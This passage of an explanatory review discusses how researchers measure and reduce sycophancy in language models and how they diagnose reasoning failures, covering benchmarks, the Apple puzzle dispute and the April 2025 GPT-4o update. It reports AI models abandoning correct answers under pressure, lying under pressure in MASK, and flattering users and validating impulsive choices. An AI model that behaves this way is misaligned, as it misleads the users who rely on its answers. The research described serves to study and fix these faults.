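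| Neutral repeat | "Please give your final answer", after either answer | Answers that change without pressure |

Suppose a model first answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. After pushback, 24 of those 80 answers become wrong, compared with 6 after a neutral repeat of the question. Pressure therefore accounts for about 18 of the changes, or 22.5% of the 80. Without the neutral repeat, the tester would have attributed all 24 changes, or 30%, to pressure. With only 80 questions, the 22.5% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points.

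Suppose pushback also makes the model correct 8 of its 20 wrong answers. Its accuracy then falls from 80% to 64%. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a general formula. If *a* is the first accuracy, *k* the share of right answers abandoned and *c* the share of wrong answers corrected, then

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*

In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.3, or −0.16. Pushback raises accuracy only if *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), which is 57% here, because a model that is usually right has more correct answers that pushback can overturn.

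Lee also found that the result depends on how much the model may write before it gives its second answer. These are the results for two open models on MMLU questions:

| Model | Reply limit | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
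| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

The 43% is more than luck would produce, because each question had four options and a model that replaced every wrong answer at random would correct only about a third of them. But the models gave their first answers without writing any reasoning, so they may have improved because they then had room to reason, not because of the pushback. Repeating the question neutrally with the same reply limit would show which it was, but Lee does not report doing this.

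### How the wording can distort the test

Small differences in the pushback can change the result more than the factor a tester wants to measure. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, audited SycEval, a benchmark that had found more sycophancy when users objected before the model answered than when they objected afterwards. The early objections always named an answer, while the milder late ones did not. With the timing unchanged, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

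One small model gave way 19 points more often, and another 8 points less often, when the instruction to reply with only a letter came in the original question instead of the pushback. Testers should therefore keep formatting instructions in the same place throughout, and test pushback that names an answer separately from pushback that doesn't.

"Are you sure?" is a poor choice for the neutral repeat. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), those words alone changed 4% to 11% of answers, compared with 15% to 34% for false counter-claims. Running each question several times with randomness on also helps. Gupta and colleagues point out that a model that gives way in 20% of runs may never do so when it always picks the most probable reply.

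### Giving way when certain and when unsure

A model that abandons a right answer may have been unsure of it from the start. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, separated these cases in seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times to see whether the answer varied. In a separate conversation, they let the model answer and then offered it a new, wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to that option:

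| Questions | All models, answer never varied | All models, answer varied | GPT-5.4, answer never varied | GPT-5.4, answer varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% | 9.8% | 16.3% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% | 5.5% | 21.9% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

Uncertainty made switching more common, so some of what testers call sycophancy probably reflects gaps in knowledge. Guo and colleagues conclude that the usual measures overestimate pure sycophancy. The overestimate is often small, though. On medical diagnosis, the models switched on 31.3% of all questions and on 29.0% of those where their answer otherwise never varied.

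Guo and colleagues also counted switches whether or not the first answer was correct. A developer who wants to rule out missing knowledge should include only questions that the model gets right every time it is asked neutrally.

Yao and colleagues measured certainty in the model's own probabilities. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability of the model's answer and *p*(*x*) that of the wrong answer the user suggests. The model's lead is the gap between them, and the push is how much of that gap the suggestion removes:

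gap = log *p*(*a*) − log *p*(*x*)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

Suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 before the suggestion and 0.5 and 0.3 after it. The gap between their natural logarithms shrinks from 2.08 to 0.51, a push of 1.57, and the model keeps its answer. The same push would have changed an answer that started with a gap of 0.51. A model can therefore change its answers less often than another because it started out more certain, even if users influence it just as much.

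Certainty protected the answer when the suggestion came before the question, but often not when it came after the model had answered. When the user replied "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, OLMo 2 abandoned every right answer in the fifth of questions where its lead was largest. Qwen2.5 Instruct abandoned only about a quarter of the right answers in its own top fifth, so the weakness depends on how developers train the model. These models had seven to eight billion parameters and answered with a single letter. A model that reasons first might behave differently.

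### When a changed answer is reasonable

Sometimes a model should change its answer because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a user's remark may contain valid evidence.

Bayes' rule shows how much weight a remark deserves. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 70% sure of A. A source that is right 90% of the time says B. The odds of A against B become 0.7 × 0.1 to 0.3 × 0.9, which leaves A with a probability of about 21%, so the model should switch. If the source is right only 55% of the time, A still has a probability of about 66%, and the model should keep its answer.

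Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is in-context updating that gives too much weight to the user's word. They tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a wrong option was right. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy.

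The researchers then told the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's mistaken belief still shifted the answers about as much as before. This counts against the idea that a model agrees in order to please the person reading. Approval training could still be the cause, because a habit learned from human ratings could persist when the user isn't going to see the reply.

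### A response to the words alone

A model may also shift towards an answer because the prompt mentions it. Yao and colleagues tested this with the sentence "One of the listed options is X", which doesn't endorse X. It produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's opinion produced. A tester should include such a sentence as a control, because otherwise they may mistake the effect of repeating a word for deference.

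The order of the text also matters. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found an effect in every model family it tested when a claim came after the question instead of before it, and links this to recent text having more influence. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, the suggestion came before the question in the single prompt but last in the conversation, so position may explain part of the difference between the two. But position can't explain why further training made models give way more often to the same objection, because the order was the same for all of them. To check for an order effect, a tester can put the same claim before the question in half of the runs and after it in the other half.

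### Agreement, praise and honesty

Sycophancy has parts that researchers can change separately. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, such as 18 − 12. They derived a steering direction for each behaviour from differences in average activations.

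In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. Steering towards false agreement changed its rate by an average of 16.6 percentage points across the layers, but changed the other two behaviours by at most about one point. So a developer who trains a model to flatter less can't assume it will also stop repeating users' mistakes.

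This seems to conflict with Shapira and colleagues' finding that sycophancy and useful updating share some parameters. When they set 1,000 parameters that supported sycophancy to zero in each of two smaller open models, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. But Vennemeyer and colleagues' main experiments compared sycophancy with agreeing with true claims that the model already knew were right, so it had nothing to learn from them. Sycophancy could be separate from agreeing with known truths and still share parameters with the ability to accept new information.

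*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from accuracy. It measures honesty by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes, and accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth. A model that gives Fosse as its belief but names Murakami under pressure is accurate but dishonest. If it names Murakami both times, it is honest but wrong. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and that leading models of the time often lied under pressure.

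*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the kinds of pressure used in MASK's more than 1,500 examples, including requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods and write disinformation. Most of this pressure comes from the task rather than from a mistaken user, so a poor MASK score is only indirect evidence of sycophancy. The "belief" that MASK elicits is also just another answer from the model, given in a setting with less reason to lie.

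### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

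OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), says that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

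OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it relied on user approval, the same thing the new reward had encouraged.

Restoring the old version removed the behaviour, but it undid all the changes at once, so it doesn't show which one caused it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, allow behavioural problems to block a release, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement.

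The paired test might not have caught this fault either. It measures whether a model abandons facts, whereas the main complaints about GPT-4o were about flattery and emotional validation. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that these share a mechanism with factual sycophancy, so developers need to test for them separately.

### Adding facts the model already has

When a model repeats a user's mistake, a developer may give it the right fact. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) shows why the result is easy to misread. Tran tested Qwen2.5-7B on 81 questions that it still answered wrongly after being asked to answer again. Asking again after that corrected two of the answers, and starting a new chat corrected none. When the user's message contained the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of them.

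The same models also adopted plausible wrong answers when the user supplied them. On two other sets of questions, 70% to 91% of the corrected answers from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 8B repeated the user's words. A model that gives the right answer after a developer adds it may therefore only be copying, even though this looks like a cure for missing knowledge.

Text that a model doesn't need can also make its answers worse. Tran found that across four models, adding a retrieved sentence that did not contain the answer made up to 70% of right answers wrong. Tran did not test retrieval as a remedy for sycophancy, so the harm could be larger or smaller when a user is also pushing a mistaken view. But if a model answers correctly until the user disagrees, connecting it to a search engine adds a risk without addressing the cause.

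### Telling the model to stand firm

Instructions against sycophancy have had mixed results. In Lee's experiment, telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports that such an instruction reduced switches from right to wrong answers by up to 6.5 percentage points. But the instruction also made DeepSeek and Doubao replace about a fifth of their right answers with expressions of uncertainty when reasoning was switched off.

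Where the instructions do work, they can also make a model reject good corrections. Shapira and colleagues gave their four leading models prompts that warned only against deferring to the user. The models then also accepted fewer suggestions from reliable sources, and the two declines were closely correlated (0.87). Even without such prompts, Claude Opus 5 resisted both users and reliable sources more than Sonnet 5 did. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Opus 5 adopted 21% of those from users and 27% of those from a reliable source, while Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%.

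Training can have the same side effect. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained some models only to keep right answers under pressure, and others also to correct wrong answers when given evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points. "Gives way" is the share of right answers the model abandoned under pressure, and "accepts evidence" is the share of wrong answers it corrected after reading a reference note.

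| Questions | Gives way, firmness training only | Accepts evidence, firmness training only | Gives way, both kinds of training | Accepts evidence, both kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (lesser-known subjects) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (checking claims) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

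Firmness training made the model give way less often on all four datasets. A developer who measured only that would have called the training a success and missed that, on EX-FEVER, it also destroyed much of the model's ability to learn from evidence. Training the model both to stay firm and to learn from evidence avoided this loss and improved both measures on three datasets, but on AQuA the model gave way more often than before.

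Neither approach worked well for Qwen3-8B, which gave way on only about 17% of its right answers before training. Firmness training raised that rate on all four sets. This is a reason to measure how often a model gives way before trying to reduce it.

Steering has the same trade-off. Lee found a setting that cut the rate at which Qwen3-4B abandoned right answers from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the rate at which the model corrected wrong answers from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy did not change. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a smaller effect from removing one direction from the activations of a 7B Qwen model, which changed its answers 4.8 percentage points less often, a reduction of about 27%.

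*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that targets the user's influence more directly. The developer asks the model a question neutrally, then trains it to give the same reply when the user says they prefer a wrong answer. The model's own neutral reply is the training target, so the developer doesn't have to supply new facts. But the method can't correct a neutral reply that was already wrong. The developer should also check that the trained model still accepts a correction backed by good evidence.

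Users can avoid some sycophancy without any change to the model. Gupta and colleagues cite research in which phrasing a message as a question instead of an assertion substantially reduced sycophancy. Users who have already told the model their opinion can open a new chat and ask again without stating it.

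## Reasoning errors: misreading the problem, choosing the wrong route, or slipping on the way

A model can hold every fact it needs, face no pressure from the user, and still get the answer wrong. People often conclude that it "cannot reason", but that phrase covers at least four different faults:

- The model misperceives the input. It counts three mugs in a photograph that shows four.
- It follows a tempting association. It advises someone to walk to a car wash because the car wash is close.
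- It slips in a long calculation, although it knows the method.
- It stops short and leaves a solution unfinished that it could have continued.

A reasoning slip is an error in choosing or carrying out the steps. Only the tempting association and the mistake in a long calculation are errors of this kind. A model that misreads a photograph may reason correctly from the misreading, and a model that stops before finishing may have made no mistake in the steps it wrote. The best-known dispute about whether models can reason was largely about whether they had made reasoning slips or had stopped before finishing.

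### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a team at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that think before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

| Puzzle | Task | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | At least 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
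| Checker Jumping | Make *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides by sliding and jumping | At least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Row *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river; no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too | Depends on the number of pairs and the boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Depends on the number of blocks |

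The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Shojaee and colleagues ran 25 attempts for each puzzle size and let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 write up to 64,000 tokens.

On the smallest puzzles, the versions of these models without thinking did at least as well as the versions with it. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed by model and puzzle, both versions scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks.

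Two other results seemed to point to a deep limit. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models used fewer reasoning tokens, although they had plenty left. When the prompt contained the full solving procedure and the models only had to follow it, they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models do not develop reasoning abilities that carry over to harder problems.

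### Impossible crossings and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied on 10 June with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus mostly wrote. Its strongest objection concerns River Crossing. Apple used a three-person boat in the larger puzzles, which makes them unsolvable with six or more pairs. Apple's program marked the models wrong for not solving these puzzles, which is a fault in the test.

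Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long, since 64,000 tokens are enough for only 12 or 13 disks at about ten tokens per move. Some models stopped on purpose before reaching that limit. One wrote that the pattern continued, but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Lawsen then asked four models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a precise success rate.

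The comment's first version contained a serious mistake, the assumption that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their thinking. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves, and a model would reach its token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models Apple tested collapsed. Lawsen conceded the mistake after readers pointed out that models don't repeat the list this way. Lawsen also corrected the number of tokens per move, which the text had given as five although the formulas used ten.

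The correction removes the simplest explanation of the collapse, that the models hit the token limit. Eight disks need 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, which is far below that limit. Lawsen now suggests that models stop early because they incorrectly estimate how many tokens they can use.

A model that stops early should leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. But in a reply to critics added to the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first error typically came around move 40 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. Stopping short can't explain a wrong move that early in the list, so it accounts for some failures but probably not most.

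The short programs are also inconclusive. They show that the models could write the method as code, but the computer ran the code and printed the moves. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the training data very probably included a program for it.

Apple's revised paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. It keeps its conclusion about River Crossing because the models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings. It also reports a test of whether random token choice had caused the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks with randomness off, but solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles and failed at nine with it on, so randomness had helped slightly.

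### A re-run with shorter answers

If long answers were the problem, a model should do better when it gives only a few moves at a time. In July 2025, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tried this in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. They asked for the next few moves, worked out the resulting position, and started a new request from there. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks.

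The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies took turns, they had trouble with as few as four. In most of those runs, the copies made only legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to the goal. They chose their steps poorly rather than slipping in carrying them out, so one puzzle can produce both kinds of error.

Results on River Crossing were very different when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It also had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version on which the models Apple tested had failed after about four moves. The hardest version had five pairs and a boat for three.

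The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, so the result with 100 pairs is less surprising than it sounds. A boat for four can take two actors and their agents across, and one of these pairs can row it back. Repeating this keeps every actor with the right agent and gets everyone across in 197 trips. The model repeated this simple routine without a mistake, but with five pairs and a boat for three, it had to search for one of very few solutions.

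### How small errors add up

A short routine can still fail if a model has to repeat it often enough. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the answer, the chance of a perfect run of *n* moves is *p*ⁿ. For the Tower of Hanoi, this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
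| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Almost 0% | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that gets 999 of every 1,000 moves right will fail about two thirds of the ten-disk puzzles. On a graph of accuracy against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally accurate on every move.

One can also turn the formula round and ask how long a task can get before the chance of a perfect run falls to *s*:

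*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing 69 moves without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 moves, and at 99.99%, about 6,930. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of success. A test of single steps would hardly show the improvement from 99.9% to 99.99%.

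This arithmetic does not fully explain Apple's results, because it assumes a constant error rate. If a model made one mistake in 40 moves on average, which roughly matches the eight-disk failures, it would complete the 31-move, five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it nearly every time. The model also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. Each move therefore seems to get harder as the puzzle grows.

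### Knowing the plan and failing to carry it out

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolates mistakes in carrying out a plan by using a task that requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt lists common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one of the words and has to add its number to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −30, the right answers are 12 and then −18.

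Without thinking, all but the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

The models evidently got worse as the conversation went on. This could have happened because the text was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations as follows:

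1. Write an artificial conversation in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers is wrong.
2. Measure the model's accuracy at turn 100.
3. Compare this with its accuracy at the start. If the earlier answers were all correct, any drop comes from the length of the text.
4. Raise the share of wrong answers. Any further drop comes from the mistakes.

Both explanations were partly right. Very large models without thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a flawless conversation, but they made more mistakes when their earlier answers contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It did not affect Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because those models did not refer back to their earlier answers in their thinking.

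Thinking also let models carry out far more steps in a single reply. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could complete with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 managed only a handful without written steps, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, completed over 100. Among the leading models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

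That figure doesn't transfer directly to the Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order, whereas each move of a disk depends on the position before it. But the experiment suggests a simpler explanation for one of Apple's most striking results, that models failed even with the solving procedure in the prompt. If a model had already learned the procedure, including it in the prompt would add no information, and the model would make mistakes about as often as before. Shojaee and colleagues thought instead that such a failure meant the model could not follow logical steps.

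Apple's evidence supports a narrower claim than its paper's title. Thinking models from the first half of 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred dependent moves, even when they knew the method and had room for the answer. Both Apple and Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models did less thinking once a puzzle was too hard for them, but neither study establishes why. The results for impossible crossings do not support Apple's claim, and the other failures do not show a general inability to reason. All the models involved are more than a year old, and GPT-5 already handled five times as many additions as its nearest rival, so eight disks is unlikely to be the limit for the leading models of late 2026.

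### Two known facts and a wrong answer

A model can also get a very short problem wrong because part of the question suggests a different answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, as one would for most errands at that distance, even though the car has to be at the car wash too.

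Hu and colleagues call such errors hallucinations, although the model invents nothing and may know every relevant fact. They built a test called TrapQA to find out how often models that make these errors know the relevant facts. The larger part of the test has 2,925 questions, each of which describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. A simple version would be a choice between Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi for a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The answer is Fermi, but a model might pick Einstein because his name so often appears with relativity.

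The procedure separates missing knowledge from a failure to use it:

1. Ask the model to choose between the two names, with no search tool.
2. Ask separately about the fact that rules out the wrong person.
3. Ask separately whether the right person fits the description on that point.
4. Among the wrong choices, count those where the model answered both separate questions correctly.
5. As a control, ask the original question again with both people's full profiles in the prompt.

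| Model | Thinking | Wrong choices | Both facts known, share of wrong choices | Wrong choices with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | High | 6.2% | 36.3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Off | 37.2% | 55.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | On | 10.6% | 45.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 11.8% | 57.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 10.3% | 53.0% | 0% |
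| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low | 2.5% | 78.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 3.2% | 80.4% | 0% |

With little thinking, Claude made 699 wrong choices, and in about 424 of them it had both facts. A developer who saw only the wrong choices would probably have blamed missing knowledge. The control could even have strengthened that belief, because adding the profiles removed nearly all the errors.

Knowledge still made a difference, since Claude chose wrongly on 19% of the questions where it had answered both separate questions correctly and on 40% of the others. It had both facts in 61% of its wrong choices, only one in 38%, and neither in 1.3%. The 61% could be a little high, because some right answers to the separate questions may have been lucky.

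With more thinking, Claude made 66 wrong choices despite knowing both facts, down from about 424. DeepSeek also improved greatly, but GPT-5.2 barely did, and Gemini made slightly more errors. Gemini's low error rates warrant some caution because it helped write the questions.

A filter that looks for uncertainty would miss most of these errors. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on the answers of a small Llama model and measured each by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, scored 0.53, while guessing would score 0.5. A program that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99, but it had information the other detectors lacked.

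The smaller part of TrapQA has 500 everyday questions like the one about the car wash. In one, a mechanic wants to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. DeepSeek chose wrongly in 36.4% of these questions, Claude in 16.2%, GPT in 8.8% and Gemini in 3.6%. The questions state the deciding condition, so retrieval would not help. But some answers depend on an unstated purpose, since someone who works at the car wash, for example, could sensibly walk there.

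### Does frequency explain the tempting answer?

Hu and colleagues explain these errors by how often the model met each association in training. In their theory, a question activates two competing associations. "50 metres" goes with walking, and "car wash" goes with bringing the car. Each has a weight *π*, its frequency in the training text, and a probability *c* of leading to its own answer once the model follows it. The theory then predicts roughly that

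P(tempting answer) / P(right answer) ≥ (*π*ₜ / *π*ᵣ) × (*c*ₜ / *c*ᵣ)

where t stands for the tempting association and r for the right one. Suppose short distances went with walking nine times as often as car washes went with bringing the car, and both values of *c* are 0.9. Walking is then at least nine times as likely as driving, so the model recommends driving at most 10% of the time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the rest of the question doesn't change the balance between the two associations. A reader who understands the question would give more weight to the car wash, but the assumption rules this out. Hu and colleagues say the assumption fits cues that rarely occurred together in training, and they also give a version in which the rest of the question can shift the balance by a limited amount. If the training text described many trips to car washes, the model could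 have learned which cue matters.

Hu and colleagues' own data count against the simplest form of the theory, in which frequency decides the answer and models should therefore favor the more famous scientist. The researchers estimated fame from the length, page views and external links of each person's Wikipedia page. With little thinking, Claude chose wrongly on 17.4% of the questions where the wrong person was more famous, and on 34.2% of the others. All eight model settings showed the same pattern.

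Hu and colleagues therefore suggest that the pull comes from particular associations, such as one between a person and an award, rather than fame in general. This is plausible, but they could not count the associations because the developers have not published the training data. The formula also has no term for thinking, although thinking made a large difference for two of the four models. The experiments give good evidence that models fail to use facts they hold, but only weak evidence that frequency is the reason. A stronger test would count the associations in a model's public training data and use the counts to predict which questions the model will get wrong.

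### When the model misreads a picture

When a question includes a picture, a model has to interpret the picture before it can reason about the question. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers collected 544 text and image questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

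The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and each solved at least one variant in every family, so they can do the tasks. But they don't do them reliably, averaging only 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. If a model miscounts the mugs in an image, a developer who has the model reason for longer will therefore probably pay for more tokens and get the same wrong count.

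Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and they looked for failures that would seem absurd to people. The 73% is therefore not the share of perception errors in everyday use. It also depends on how many of the questions contain pictures.

Another picture test gives a lower figure. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to wrong inferences about things the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. One picture shows horses pulling ploughs, and the question is whether the chains bear the plough's weight. They do, because they are taut. According to Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on all three attempts that the chains hang slack. A model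 that starts from slack chains will reach the wrong conclusion even if it understands ploughs well.

Asking a model again doesn't reliably help with such errors, and neither does having it inspect an image more. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, 61.8% of the counting questions were not solved by any of the first eight models in any of three runs. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on scientific images, which they could inspect with tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but they scored about the same (60% and 59%).

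### Asking the model to check its own work

An easy response to any reasoning error is to ask the model to check and correct its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the time struggled to do this without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse. A model checks its answer with the same abilities it used to write it. If those abilities don't let it spot its errors, asking it to check mainly gives it a chance to replace right answers with wrong ones.

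The title is too sweeping for later thinking models, which can correct themselves on some problems, though not reliably on the hardest ones. In Apple's medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often tried wrong solutions first and then found a right one later in the same reasoning trace, with no outside help. But on easy puzzles it kept exploring wrong solutions after finding a right one, and on the hardest puzzles it often stuck with an early wrong attempt.

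Prompting a model to check its work is also different from training it to think. When Sinha and colleagues told non-thinking models to verify their running totals, earlier mistakes still led to new ones. Removing the earlier turns reduced the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also described a "blind spot" in how language models correct themselves.

As with pushback, a second answer may be better only because the model had more room to reason. If the model does equally well in a new chat with the same room to reason but without the first answer, the request to check added nothing.

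A check is much more useful when it adds new information. For example, a program can go through a list of moves and find the first illegal one, a calculator can redo a sum, and a person can describe a picture correctly. In a long task, it also helps to start a new conversation from the last position a program has confirmed, so that the model doesn't continue from its own mistakes.

### A check for each cause

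The tester should keep the model and its settings the same and change only what the check requires:

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that points to this cause | Fix to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Replace the picture with a description that a person has verified | The model now answers correctly, and its own description of the picture was wrong | A model that reads pictures better, or the data as text |
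| Tempting association | Ask for each relevant fact in a separate chat, such as where a car must be to get washed | The model knows the facts but still gives the tempting answer to the full question | More thinking, or a prompt to name the deciding condition first |
| Slip in a long calculation | Supply the method and all the data, then vary the length of the task | Short versions succeed, and long ones contain a wrong step | Code, thinking, or shorter stretches with a check after each |
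| Stopping short | Check every step up to the point where the answer ends, then ask the model to continue | All the steps are right, and it continues correctly | A higher limit on length, several requests, or a program that prints the answer |

The advice to name the deciding condition first follows a proposal by Hu and colleagues, who have not tested it.

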